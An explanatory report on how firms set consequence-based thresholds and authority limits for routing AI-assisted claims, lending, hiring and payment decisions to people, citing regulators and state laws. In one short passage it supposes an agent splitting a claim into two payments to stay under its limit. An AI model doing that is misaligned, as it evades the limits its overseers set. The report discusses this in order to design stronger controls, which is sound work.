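# Consequence-Level Thresholds for AI-Assisted Decisions in Claims, Underwriting, Hiring and Transaction Monitoring

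## What is a consequence-level threshold, and where does it act?

Insurers, lenders, employers and banks use artificial intelligence (AI) to make, recommend or rank decisions about people and money. A consequence-level threshold is a rule that sets which of these decisions the system may complete alone and which must go to a person, based on the harm a mistake could cause. Most systems attach a confidence score to each proposal, but the score measures only how likely it is to be right.

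An insurer's system proposes to pay $300 for a cracked windscreen and, in another file, to refuse further nursing care to a woman recovering from a stroke. Both proposals have a score of 95%. Suppose the score is calibrated, meaning that about 95 in every 100 proposals with this score are right. Then around five in a hundred windscreen payments are wrong, and the insurer loses at most $1,500. In a hundred refusals of care, around five patients go without nursing that their policy covers. Some pay for it themselves, and some go home too early. A successful appeal two months later returns the money but not the lost weeks of recovery. The insurer can sensibly let the system pay for the windscreen but not refuse the care. Raising the required score to 97% would not help much, because three patients in a hundred would still go without care and nobody would have looked at their files.

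Sending everything to a person would avoid the choice, but it would take staff time and cause delays. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, has called this approach "unlikely to be realistic" for AI agents (systems that take actions as well as produce answers). The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), which covers meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025, reports similar views from firms, with several participants wanting more weight on testing, monitoring and limits around outcomes.

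### The four workflows

This report covers AI-shaped decisions, which are those that an AI system makes, recommends, ranks or materially informs. The definition has to be wide because a person often signs the final decision after a system has determined most of it. An escalation threshold is the point at which such a decision passes from automatic handling to a person, and its location differs in each workflow.

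A motor or household insurance claim arrives as a form with photographs and a repair estimate, and a health claim as a clinician's request with medical records. The system extracts the facts, compares them with the policy, estimates what the insurer owes and scores the chance of fraud. It then proposes payment, refusal or a request for more information. A claims handler (in health insurance, perhaps a nurse or doctor) takes over the claims that the system does not complete. The outcome for the customer is full payment, part payment, a refusal or a fraud investigation.

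Underwriting comes earlier, when an insurer or lender decides whether to take someone on and at what price. An application lists the applicant's income, debts and repayment history or, for insurance, details of their house, car or health. The model estimates the chance of default or the likely cost of claims, and the firm's rules turn that estimate into a proposed price or limit. Underwriters review borderline and large cases. Applicants are often accepted on worse terms, such as a smaller loan, a higher premium or a policy that excludes a bad back. Any of these can be an adverse decision, meaning one that goes against the person concerned.

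In hiring, an employer with 400 applications for one post may have a system read the CVs, score tests or recorded interviews, and rank the candidates. A recruiter reads the top of the list, and a hiring manager interviews a few people and picks one. If the recruiter stops at the twentieth name, the system has in effect rejected 380 candidates, although it was only asked to rank them and nobody recorded a decision about them. The twentieth place is an unwritten escalation threshold. It works in the opposite direction to the one in the nursing case, because people review the favourable cases and the adverse ones go through unseen.

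Banks monitor transactions for payment fraud and money laundering. A payment-fraud model scores each payment before the money leaves, and the bank releases the payment, holds it while someone contacts the customer, or blocks it. Monitoring for money laundering mostly examines patterns in past account activity. The system raises an alert, an analyst closes it or passes it to an investigator, and the bank may then report the customer to the authorities or close the account. The customer may never learn of the alert.

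### Thresholds on score, size and outcome

A system can refer a decision to a person because the model's confidence is low, because the sum is large, or because of the action it proposes. Firms tend to speak of "the threshold" as if there were only one, but a rule that covers one of these reasons does not cover the others.

A score threshold acts on the model's output. For example, the system completes a case if the model's confidence is at least 95% and otherwise passes it on. How well the threshold controls the rate of errors that get through depends on how well the scores are calibrated, and calibration across all cases is not enough. Suppose an insurer's system gives 1,000 claims a score of 95%, and 50 of the proposals turn out to be wrong, as the score implies. Of these claims, 900 were proposed payments, with 20 errors, and 100 were proposed refusals, with 30 errors. The refusals were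 wrong 30% of the time, although their score implied 5%.

A size threshold acts on the amount of money at stake, such as a payment, loan or transfer. It derives from the authority limit, the largest or most serious decision that a person or system may complete without approval from above. It caps the loss from any single decision, but it works badly where money is a poor measure of harm. A cheap treatment can matter a great deal to the patient. A job application has no natural amount. An employer could use the seniority of the post instead, but rejection may hurt a cleaner more than a director.

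An outcome threshold acts on the type of decision the system proposes. An insurer may let its system pay claims but never refuse them, and a bank may let its system hold a payment for an hour but not close an account. A proposed refusal or closure goes to a person, whatever the score or the sum. This is the threshold that stops the refusal of nursing care. It is also the closest to a consequence level, which grades each decision by how much harm an error could do, to whom, and how easily someone could undo it.

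An insurer can put all three into one routing rule. With illustrative numbers, the rule for each claim might run:

1. If the system proposes anything other than full payment, send the claim to a person.
2. If the payment is above $1,000, send the claim to a person.
3. If the score is below 95%, send the claim to a person.
4. Otherwise, pay.

The $300 windscreen claim with a score of 95% passes every test, and the system pays it. The first line stops the nursing refusal, and would stop a refusal of the windscreen claim even at a score of 99%. The second line stops a $4,000 payment for water damage whatever its score, and the third stops a windscreen claim with blurred photographs and a score of 80%. The order of the first three lines doesn't affect which claims reach a person, but the line that stops a claim can help decide who reviews it: a clinician for the care refusal, a senior handler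 for the large payment, and any handler for the blurred photographs. A firm can also make the lines depend on each other, for instance by accepting a score of 90% up to $200 and requiring 98% above that. Where to set these thresholds depends on the cost of errors and reviews.

One weakness of the rule is that it applies to each claim separately. If the limit is $1,000 per claim, the same $300 mistake repeated in 10,000 claims costs $3 million without exceeding the limit on any of them.

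Regulators have moved towards rules of this kind, at least in outline, though none of the guidance described here gives a number for the threshold. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), expects firms to automate more where a task is routine and easy to reverse, and to apply stronger controls where an action is high in value or material to a customer's outcome. These tests depend on size and outcome, not on the model's confidence. Mills also sets out five roles for the human, from operating the AI as a tool to observing it. A routing rule in effect moves individual cases between two of these roles, because a person approves the cases above the threshold and only observes afterwards how the system handled the rest. Hong Kong's securities regulator also wants controls in proportion to an application's permissions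 and potential impact, and does not require a person to approve every output, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！*, a Chinese-language news report. The FCA's observations on good and poor practice list "escalation triggers" among the things it expects, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

### Two directions of error, and base rates

A wrong adverse decision goes against someone when it should have been favourable. A wrong favourable decision is the reverse. Each workflow produces both.

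| Workflow | Wrong adverse decision | Wrong favourable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Refusing a valid claim for storm damage | Paying for a staged car accident |
| Underwriting | Declining a borrower who would have repaid | Lending to an applicant who invented an income |
| Hiring | Screening out a candidate who would have done the job well | Hiring a candidate who cannot do the job |
| Transaction monitoring | Blocking an honest customer's house deposit | Clearing a transfer of drug money |

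The usual statistical terms, false positive and false negative, are confusing here because their meaning depends on what the model is built to detect. In a fraud model, a false positive is an honest payment that the bank blocks. In a model that identifies claims fit to pay, it is an invalid claim that the insurer pays. A fraud team and a claims team can therefore agree to "reduce false positives" and mean opposite things.

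Moving a score threshold usually trades one kind of error for another. If a bank blocks payments at a lower fraud score, it stops more fraud but also blocks more payments from honest customers. How bad the trade is depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are fraudulent (or invalid, or unsuitable).

Suppose a bank screens 100,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent, a base rate of one in a thousand. Its model flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the honest ones. That gives 90 correct flags and 999 wrong ones (1% of 99,900), so about 8% of the 1,089 flagged payments are fraudulent. If the bank blocked every flagged payment, about eleven of every twelve blocked payments would be honest. Yet the model classifies 99% of all payments correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. A model that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

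Suppose the same model screens a stream of payments in which one in twenty is fraudulent, such as transfers to accounts that other banks have already reported. Out of 100,000 payments, it flags 4,500 of the 5,000 fraudulent ones and 950 of the 95,000 honest ones, so about 83% of its flags are right. Automatic blocking might be defensible in this stream but not in the first, so a firm cannot copy a threshold from one product or customer group to another without checking the base rate. The same arithmetic applies to human screeners.

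### How far firms have automated such decisions

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England ran with the FCA, was published on 26 October 2026. It drew answers from 196 firms, and 105 of them completed the full version, which included detailed questions on agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of those 105, 80% reported agents that support decisions, 46% reported agents that carry out actions within preset rules, 22% reported agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% reported agents that start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. The shares overlap because one firm can run several agents. No more than 9% used agents to approve customer outcomes, initiate payments or execute trades, or planned to in the coming year.

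Automation extends beyond the 2%. A system that pays any windscreen claim under $1,000 and passes on the rest would presumably fall in the 46%, because it acts within preset rules, in this case the threshold. It is unclear how many of the 46% handle customers' cases, and the most common agents do office productivity and coding work. The question also left out a lot of older automation. Rules-based systems and narrow machine-learning models have long supported fraud detection, credit scoring and underwriting, as Mills notes, but many of them would not count as agents.

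The previous edition of the survey, from November 2024, did cover AI uses of every kind. According to a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, more than half of all use cases involved some automated decision-making, about 24% were semi-autonomous, with human oversight for critical or ambiguous decisions, and 2% were fully autonomous. That 2% is a share of use cases, while the 2026 figure is a share of firms, so the two can't be compared to show a trend.

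Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that even the newer results describe only the firms that took part, not the whole sector. Counting firms also hides how unevenly they use AI. Ten respondents accounted for 43% of the AI systems reported and 62% of those that firms rated as highly material, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). What a few large firms allow their systems to do may matter more to customers than any of the percentages above.

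EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Mitton and Smith (2026) report in *Generative AI EU Market Survey* that about 64% of the uses were internal and that insurers had little appetite for letting AI agents deal with customers. Most applications were still proofs of concept, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). These figures exclude the older scoring models that insurers use in claims and pricing.

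Surveys with a commercial sponsor give much higher numbers. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports on a study of 300 banks by FT Longitude with the software companies SAS and Microsoft, in which 299 used AI in credit and risk decisions and 76% expected autonomous decisions at scale by 2031. The consultancy EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports that 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Differences in respondents and questions help explain the gap between this figure and the 9% ceiling in the British survey. EY asked 1,754 senior leaders across business and government, and its "material business decisions" include signing contracts, while the regulators asked financial firms about specific acts such as approving a customer's outcome. The regulators' question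 is more relevant to claims, lending and payments, so their answer deserves more weight there.

None of these figures gives the share of job applicants whom a system rejects before a person reads their applications. Financial supervisors survey financial firms about financial services, and EY's headline figures do not separate out recruitment.

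## How can decisions be graded by consequence and authority assigned?

To use an outcome threshold, a firm must decide in advance which outcomes are serious enough to need a person and how senior that person must be. It does this by giving each type of decision a consequence level, and each level an authority limit. Regulators published much guidance on this in 2026, most of it specific to AI. The guidance shows what supervisors consider sensible but gives little evidence of how well any particular grading works.

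### Six dimensions of consequence

Firms can start by grading decisions by the loss an error would cause. They can easily mistake this for the amount on the file, but the loss may be much larger or smaller. If a bank wrongly blocks a $40,000 house deposit on the day of the purchase and releases it two days later, the bank loses nothing and the buyer gets all the money back, but the buyer may lose the house because the seller has gone to someone else. A lender that approves a bad $40,000 loan will often recover part of it.

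It also matters who bears the loss, because a firm notices its own losses first. An insurer loses money when it pays an invalid claim and saves money when it refuses a valid one, so if it graded decisions by its own losses, it would rank the wrongful refusal as the safer mistake. A bank that clears a criminal transfer may lose nothing at the time, and the victims of the crime may not be its customers. Losing the same sum also hurts some people more than others. An insurer won't notice $900 for a broken boiler, but a policyholder without savings may spend the winter without heating if the claim is refused.

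Reversing a decision does not always reverse its effects. A bank can release a held payment in seconds, but it can rarely recover an instant payment once a fraudster has moved the money on. For a suspicious transfer, a short hold is therefore easier to undo than a release, even though the hold is the adverse decision. Health claims usually work the other way, because an insurer can absorb a wrong payment, but reversing a denial later can't give the patient the missed treatment on time. A firm therefore can't assume that the favourable decision is always the safe one.

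Some errors are discovered much sooner than others. A shopper whose card is declined at the till phones the bank within minutes. A lender may not learn that it misjudged a borrower until repayments stop two years later, after it has used the same model on other applicants. An employer that screens out a good candidate will probably never learn of the mistake.

People can contest a decision only if they know about it, have some idea of the reason, know where to object and get an answer while it still matters. A claimant with a refusal letter has most of this. A job applicant whose CV nobody opened gets a polite email with no reason in it, and a bank may have to keep a money-laundering investigation secret from the customer. Complaints are also one of the cheapest ways for a firm to discover its errors, so a decision that nobody can contest deserves a higher grade. (In some cases the law requires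 human review whatever grade the firm assigns.)

Finally, the same error may hit many people. A rough formula for the total is:

total loss = decisions per day × share affected × loss per error × days until someone notices

If an insurer underpays each of 50 claims a day by $40 and nobody notices for 240 working days, customers lose $480,000. If it overpays one claim by $20,000 and discovers the error the next week, it loses $20,000 at most. An insurer that graded each case separately would rank the overpayment far above any of the underpayments.

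A monetary scale measures the first of these dimensions imperfectly and mostly misses the rest. But a firm that scores all six must still combine them into one grade, and averaging does this badly. Suppose an insurer scores each dimension from 1 to 5, and its refusal of a $600 course of medication gets 1 for size, 5 for who bears the loss, 5 for reversibility, 2 for delay, 2 for contestability and 1 for repetition. The average is about 2.7, near the middle of the scale, because the low price partly offsets the permanent harm. Taking the highest score avoids this but puts almost every adverse decision in the top grade, since the person concerned nearly always bears the loss. A workable compromise is to let the severity of the harm to the person and its reversibility set a minimum grade, which the other dimensions can raise but never lower, so that the refusal starts at a high grade whatever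 the medication costs.

### Materiality and risk

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, makes a related distinction between the materiality of an AI use case and its risk in the consultation draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026). Materiality is the importance of the use case to the institution's viability, critical operations and ability to meet key legal obligations, including those towards customers. Risk refers to the attributes that could harm the institution or its customers, such as the system's autonomy, its access to data and other systems, and how feasible human oversight is. A firm may assess both in one process, but a use case can be low on one and high on the other.

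The FSB's example is an AI agent that performs a low-materiality task but has access to IT systems or a large amount of sensitive data. An insurer might use such an agent to file incoming letters about claims. If it stops working, staff file the letters by hand for a day. But if the agent can edit customer records in order to file letters, it may also be able to change the bank account where the insurer sends a payment. Although the filing task belongs at the lowest grade, the agent's permissions belong much higher. Often the best response is to remove its permission to edit records, which costs less than paying someone to watch the agent.

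The FSB also separates inherent risk, which exists before controls, from residual risk, which remains after them. It expects firms to repeat both assessments, because many start with AI in non-critical operations and extend it as they gain confidence. As a result, a grade assigned during the pilot can easily be too low two years later.

The draft offers no scale for either materiality or risk, and it applies both to whole use cases. Nakhile Consulting argued in its consultation response that AI risk takes effect in individual decisions, such as a declined loan or a suspended account, and that firms should attach materiality, accountability and oversight to classes of decision. Classes of decision are the better unit for claims, lending, hiring and payments. One claims system can produce both a windscreen payment and a refusal of nursing care, and a single grade for the system would be too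 strict for one or too lax for the other. However, permissions belong to the whole system, so a firm needs a grade for each class of decision and another for what the system could do if it went wrong.

The final guidance appeared on 15 October 2026. It contains 12 practices that firms can tailor to their circumstances, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). The FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents after the consultation. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, which are in effect escalation thresholds.

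### What the human does at each grade

A grade is of little use until the firm specifies what a person must do with the decisions in it. The FSB draft lists six common forms of human oversight. With a "human in the command", people decide beforehand how much autonomy the system gets and set its guardrails. With a "human in the loop", a person approves every decision before it takes effect, as in the FSB's example of a health insurance claim. With a "human on the loop", a person steps in periodically or when necessary, for instance when the model's confidence is low. "AI in the loop" means that AI helps the overseers, perhaps by raising alerts for them to answer. A "kill switch" lets people stop the system or return its work to staff in stages. "Contestability" lets the people affected appeal afterwards.

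A firm can combine these forms of oversight within a single grade. For example, it could let a system pay small claims with a person on the loop, keep a kill switch for the whole system and offer every claimant an appeal. The FSB adds that overseers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. How much protection any of these forms gives also depends heavily on how well reviewers catch errors in practice.

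The five roles that Mills sets out for the human lie on a single spectrum of growing AI autonomy:

- Operator: the human uses AI as a tool.
- Collaborator: the human and the AI plan and act together.
- Consultant: the AI compares options and recommends one, and the human decides.
- Approver: the AI prepares an action, and the human authorises it.
- Observer: the AI acts continuously within agreed limits, and the human monitors the outcomes.

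Mills thinks that few parts of financial services will become entirely autonomous. The spectrum of autonomy, combined with the review's call for stronger controls on high-value or material actions, gives a simple risk-tiered model in which people observe routine decisions and are more closely involved in serious ones.

For adverse decisions, moving the human from consultant to approver may matter more than the labels suggest, even though a human signs the file in both roles. A clinician who is given the options and the evidence has to make up her own mind. If she is given a finished refusal letter and an "approve" button instead, she can agree with one click but needs hours to disagree.

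### How firms delegate authority to people

Firms had rules for who may decide what long before AI. An insurer typically gives each claims handler a written limit. A new handler might settle claims up to $5,000 and a senior one up to $50,000, while a manager or committee decides anything larger. A handler whose claim exceeds the limit still investigates it, then refers it upwards with a recommendation.

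An underwriter's authority letter usually combines a limit on the sum she can accept with other conditions. It may list the types of business and the countries she can insure, and the features, such as a timber roof or an earlier fire, that require her to refer the application. Lenders set similar limits for their credit officers, often with a credit committee holding the highest authority. For large payments, banks use dual approval, in which one employee enters the payment and another releases it.

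In the Lloyd's of London insurance market, an insurer can also authorise an outside company, called a coverholder, to issue policies on its behalf under a binding authority agreement. The agreement limits the size of the risks the coverholder can accept, and normally also the total premium it can write during the period. The premium limit is a useful precedent for AI because it is a cumulative cap, which limits what many decisions can add up to even when each one is within the size limit.

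Most of these limits protect the firm from mistaken approvals by restricting how much someone may pay, lend, insure or send. Refusing often requires less authority. A recruiter who needs a director's signature to hire one person can usually reject the other 399 applicants herself. Some insurers do require a second signature to refuse a claim. But a firm that copied its staff limits onto an AI system would probably cap what the system could pay but not what it could refuse.

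### What changes when the delegate is an AI system

The FSB's June draft suggested adapting human resources controls so that firms treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". The final version drops the phrase and, according to CNA, tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This was a good change. Authority limits still make sense for an AI system, but they work for people partly because of things not written in the authority letter.

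One of these is pace. A handler with a $1,000 limit per claim who settles 20 claims a day can misspend at most $20,000 a day, while a system with the same limit that settles 5,000 claims a day can misspend $5 million. Nobody needed to write down a cumulative cap for the handler because the slower pace already limited the total.

People also make different mistakes from one another. Suppose an insurer's handlers get 2% of claims wrong, and their errors are independent. In 10,000 claims, the insurer can expect about 200 errors, and the total will usually fall between 170 and 230. Suppose instead that a system has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that makes it get every claim wrong. The average is still 200 errors, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000. Real systems fall between these extremes, and a firm can learn very little from the average error rate about where its own system falls.

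Correlated errors also weaken dual approval. If each of two checkers misses 10% of errors independently, both miss only 1%. More generally, if each misses a share p and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p at 10% and r at 0.5, this gives 5.5%. If the two checkers are copies of the same model and miss exactly the same cases, it gives 10%, so the second check adds nothing. The FSB draft lists dual approval above a certain payment amount among its possible controls for agents. A firm that wants this control should make sure at least one approval comes from a person or a system that fails in different ways from the other approver.

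Mills warns that shared models, datasets and suppliers could produce similar behaviour across firms. A borrower whom one lender wrongly declines can normally try another. But if the lenders all use similar models, they may all decline her, and a decision that each lender graded as moderate becomes much more serious for her.

An AI system has no personal liability. A claims handler who exceeds her authority can lose her job, and an underwriter with poor results can lose her authority letter, so both have a reason to refer doubtful cases. An AI system refers a case only when its design or instructions make it do so. Legal responsibility stays with the firm and its people. The UK's Senior Managers Regime makes named executives answerable for parts of a business. Mills found no firm that wanted to change this arrangement, but expects accountability to become harder to trace as AI models change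 and firms rely more on outside providers. Each grant of authority to an AI system therefore needs a named person who answers for it.

PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final guidance's warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if they gain new tools or receive new prompts. Although an underwriter's authority letter can reasonably last a year, an agent's authority should lapse whenever someone changes its model, tools or instructions, until the firm has tested the new version.

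One advantage of delegating to AI is that a firm can build the limit into the payment system so that the agent cannot exceed it, whereas a person can ignore a written limit. The limit has to apply to the whole claim rather than to each payment, because an agent with a goal of closing files quickly might otherwise settle an $1,800 claim in two payments of $900, as some people would.

### An illustrative authority table

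The table below is an example with invented figures for an imaginary mid-sized firm. Decisions have the "same reason" if they rest on the same policy clause or rule. Where the model's output includes no clear reason, they have the "same reason" if they share a product, an outcome and a model version.

| Level | One example from each workflow | What the AI may do | Who approves | Cumulative cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
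| 1. Small, easy to correct | Claims: pay $300 for a windscreen. Underwriting: renew a home policy on the same terms. Hiring: book an interview with a candidate the recruiter has chosen. Monitoring: ask a customer to confirm a $60 card payment. | Complete the decision | Nobody for each case; a named manager answers for the group | A person checks a sample after 200 decisions for the same reason; the system stops at $50,000 a day |
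| 2. Moderate, correctable with some effort | Claims: pay $900 for a stolen bicycle. Underwriting: approve a $1,000 overdraft. Hiring: invite an applicant to a first interview. Monitoring: hold a $2,000 transfer for up to an hour. | Act and report at once | A trained employee reviews the action the same day, or within the hour for a held payment | A person checks a sample after 50 decisions for the same reason; the system stops at $25,000 a day |
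| 3. Significant | Claims: pay $4,000 for water damage. Underwriting: exclude back pain from an income-protection policy. Hiring: leave an applicant off the shortlist. Monitoring: close a money-laundering alert. | Prepare one action | A handler, underwriter, recruiter or analyst, before the action takes effect | A senior colleague re-examines a sample after 50 approvals for the same reason |
| 4. Serious, hard to undo | Claims: refuse a $15,000 storm claim. Underwriting: decline a mortgage. Hiring: withdraw a job offer after a background check. Monitoring: close a customer's account. | Set out evidence and options | A senior specialist | The head of department reviews the pattern after 10 decisions a month for the same reason |
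| 5. Severe, or affecting many people at once | Claims: refuse nursing care after a stroke. Underwriting: stop insuring homes in a flood-prone district. Hiring: exclude everyone with a two-year career gap. Monitoring: close the accounts of all money-transfer businesses. | Collect and summarise records | Two senior people, one from outside the business unit; one must be a clinician for a care decision | The AI completes none; the board sees the monthly total |

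In Mills's terms, people observe at levels 1 and 2, approve at level 3, use the AI as a consultant at level 4 and operate it as a tool at level 5. A small adverse decision can be graded at a higher level than a larger favourable one, which a scale based only on money would not allow.

Three of the level 5 examples are rules rather than single cases. When someone changes a rule, they make a decision about everyone it covers. Without an entry for such changes, an engineer could exclude thousands of applicants by editing one setting, and nobody would have to sign off on it.

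Following the table takes a lot of time in hiring. If a recruiter spends two minutes on each of 380 rejected applications, she needs nearly 13 hours, and the employer probably bought the system to save that time. The employer could instead have her read only a random sample and the applications just below the cut-off. That may be reasonable, but it would in effect treat most rejections as level 2 decisions, and the employer should make that choice openly.

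### Thousands of small, identical errors

Suppose an insurer lowers the excess (the part of each loss that the customer pays) on windscreen claims from $100 to $60, but nobody updates the claims system, which still deducts $100. At 50 such claims a day, the system underpays 12,000 claims by a total of $480,000 over 240 working days.

All these claims belong at level 1. The routing rule from the windscreen example would let them through, because the system proposes what it calculates as full payment, the sums are small and the confidence scores are high. Few customers compare a payment with the policy wording, and fewer still will argue over $40. The insurer's claims costs are slightly below budget, so its finance department has no reason to investigate. The payments also stay well under the $50,000 daily cap. With a repair bill of $300, the system pays $200 on each claim, or $10,000 a day.

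The cap on the number of decisions made for the same reason does help. On the fourth day the system reaches 200 claims under the same excess clause, and a person checks a sample against the policy. Since the error affects every claim, she will find it in the first file she checks properly. By then 200 customers have lost a total of $8,000, and the insurer can repay them within the week.

The figure of 200 comes from a simple calculation. If every decision in a batch could be wrong, the largest batch a firm can allow between checks is:

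batch size = largest tolerable loss ÷ loss per error

With a tolerable loss of $8,000 and an error of $40 per decision, the system can make 200 decisions between checks. But the insurer does not know in advance that each error will be $40. If the system could get the whole $300 wrong each time, the limit would be only 26 decisions. So 200 is right only if errors are small. Management has to choose the $8,000 figure, since no formula can determine it.

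Less uniform errors are harder to catch. If the flaw affects only ten of the 200 claims, someone who reads ten files at random has about a 40% chance of finding one of them, and would have to read about 50 for a 95% chance. Grouping decisions by reason is also difficult when there are no clear reasons for the model's decisions. If a system undervalues one make of car, its errors will be spread over many clauses and repair types, and each group may look normal.

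After a hailstorm, an insurer may receive thousands of valid claims, and a cap that stops payments would delay them when customers most need the money. The count-based caps in the table therefore trigger a sample check and let the work continue, while the dollar caps stop the system. A firm would need to raise the dollar caps quickly after a storm, so someone also needs the authority to do that.

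### Published schemes and their numbers

The Jersey Financial Services Commission (JFSC), the island's financial regulator, has a simpler scale. The "materiality ladder" in its *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey’s financial services sector* (2026) sorts AI use cases into low, medium and higher impact, based on eight factors: customer impact, regulatory reporting, financial crime, data sensitivity, autonomy, complexity, reversibility and reliance on third parties. At the low level, a firm records the use case and gives it an owner. The medium level adds formal internal approval and defined human oversight, and the higher level adds senior approval, independent challenge and a manual override. These are mostly approvals of the use case, so a firm still has to decide who approves the refusal of a particular loan.

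The ladder contains no numerical thresholds and no rule for combining the factors, and the JFSC presents it as an aid rather than a checklist. People can therefore disagree about which level applies. For example, a tool that helps sort money-laundering alerts fits both the medium level, which covers support for "detection, triage or monitoring", and the higher level, which covers use in transaction monitoring.

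A more serious difficulty is that a firm can lower a use case's grade by adding a human reviewer, even though the grade is supposed to help determine how much review is needed. Under the ladder, a use case that directly affects customers can count as medium impact if it has meaningful human review. If the reviewer turns out to approve everything, the grade was wrong from the start. The FSB avoids this problem by separating inherent from residual risk, so the firm grades the decision before it considers the effect of human review.

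*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from Santander's AI research laboratory, proposes a protocol with five numerical "gates" that a job role must pass before a firm automates it. Automation must bring a net benefit of at least 15%, and the role must score below 0.70, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each of four risks: loss of staff expertise, loss of resilience, regulatory exposure and loss of trust. A role that passes every gate must also have a weighted average risk score below 0.60. Otherwise, a role that scored 0.65 on all four risks would pass, although none of its scores is low.

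The regulatory score shows how the arithmetic works:

regulatory exposure = 0.4 × consequentiality + 0.4 × jurisdiction + 0.2 × reversal cost

Consequentiality covers customer impact, involvement in credit decisions and sensitive data. The jurisdiction score reflects local oversight requirements and past sanctions, and reversal cost is the expense of bringing human oversight back. A role with the maximum consequentiality of 1, a jurisdiction score of 0.4 and a reversal cost of 0.3 has a total of 0.62, so it passes the gate. It passes even though harm to customers is rated at the top of the scale, because the lenient jurisdiction and low reversal cost bring down the average.

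The weights behind the calculations are judgements. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues say that they set them by internal expert consensus in early 2026, and that the weights are a research configuration, not Santander's official policy. They use 0.70 at all four risk gates so that the same score gets the same treatment everywhere, but a uniform 0.50 would also do that. They calibrated the 0.60 against their own four worked examples. In three of those examples, raising the thresholds by up to 14% wouldn't change the gate decisions. This is some evidence that the results don't depend on the exact thresholds, but it doesn't show that 0.70 matches any particular amount of harm. The 15% also looks like a convention.

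The protocol also has a cumulative measure, "automation debt", the share of a process's working time that the firm has automated. It triggers a warning at 0.80, unless regulation requires a human at some step. In the example of a five-step loan process, automating every step gives a score of 1.00 and a warning. Putting underwriting under legally required human supervision lowers the score to 0.80 and cancels the warning. The measure shows how much a firm depends on automation, but it would not detect the underpaid windscreen claims. It also weights each step by minutes, so an hour of paperwork counts for more than a two-minute decision on the loan.

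Among its example roles, the protocol gives the human more authority over a branch adviser's conversations than over loan approvals, which is odd if the aim is to match authority to consequence. A UK loan-approval role scores about 0.85 on regulatory exposure, and the protocol puts it in a category where the AI executes and a human supervises. A branch adviser scores about 0.90 on loss of trust, partly because customers expect to meet a person, and goes in a category where the AI assists and the human decides.

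## Which decisions does the law already reserve to a person?

The law fixes some entries in a firm's authority table, and the firm decides the rest. Santander's protocol scores legal exposure and lets a low reversal cost offset it, but a firm can't offset a legal duty this way. If a statute requires a doctor to review every refusal of care, an accurate model or an easy appeal doesn't remove that requirement.

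Legislators use different criteria to decide which decisions need a person. Several US states go by the outcome, and let software help approve medical care but not refuse it alone. The European Union's AI Act goes by the type of decision, such as lending or hiring. European data protection law and a new employment law in California go by how much of the decision the software made. Most of these rules apply only where software is involved, although Iowa and Utah also regulate the human reviewer when no AI is used.

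### Software may approve care but not refuse it alone

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before giving a treatment, which is called prior authorization. Utilization review is the insurer's check that the care is medically necessary. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on the use of AI in these decisions in 2025, according to Mondaq, and more states followed in 2026. The laws' requirements for the reviewer differ considerably.

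The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* bars AI from issuing an adverse determination to a patient until a qualified human reviewer has carried out a utilization review in which a "clinical peer" participates. The AI must never supersede that peer's judgment. An earlier version, *S. B. 444*, gave the peer's judgment the same protection but otherwise required only that AI not be the "sole basis" of a refusal. The final wording is stricter because it requires the review to come before the refusal, but it doesn't specify how much the clinical peer must do to participate.

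The Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2635* keeps the "sole basis" test for AI and adds a much stricter rule for human reviewers. If a physician requested the treatment, only a physician in the same or a similar specialty, with the training to treat the patient's condition, may deny or downgrade the request. The reviewer must sign a statement giving the specific reasons, and the review organisation must supply a written attestation of the reviewer's qualifications. The requesting physician can demand a conversation with a qualified reviewer within seven business days of the denial, and a different reviewer must handle any appeal.

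The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) require anyone who refuses care on clinical grounds to exercise "independent medical judgment" and not to rely solely on recommendations "from any other source". The operative clause doesn't name AI, but this wording covers a model's output as well as a colleague's note. Oddly, a reviewer who doesn't know the condition may consult a specialist instead of exercising independent judgment, though the ban on sole reliance still applies.

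Under the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139*, an insurer may use AI to speed up approvals, but a licensed professional competent in the clinical issues must review and approve any denial based on medical necessity. The AI system must draw on the patient's own history and circumstances, not only on data about groups.

Indiana's law covers payment after treatment. When an insurer downcodes a claim, it changes the billing code to one that pays less, and the doctor's practice absorbs the loss (Physicians Practice, *AI is cutting your claims. A new Indiana law fights back*, 2026). The Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026) forbids insurers to downcode on grounds of medical necessity based solely on an automated tool, unless an employee or contractor has reviewed the patient's medical record.

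| State | What the insurer may not do | Who must take part | What that person must do | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Let AI issue a refusal before a human review | A qualified reviewer and a clinical peer | Carry out the review; the peer must participate | 1 January 2027 |
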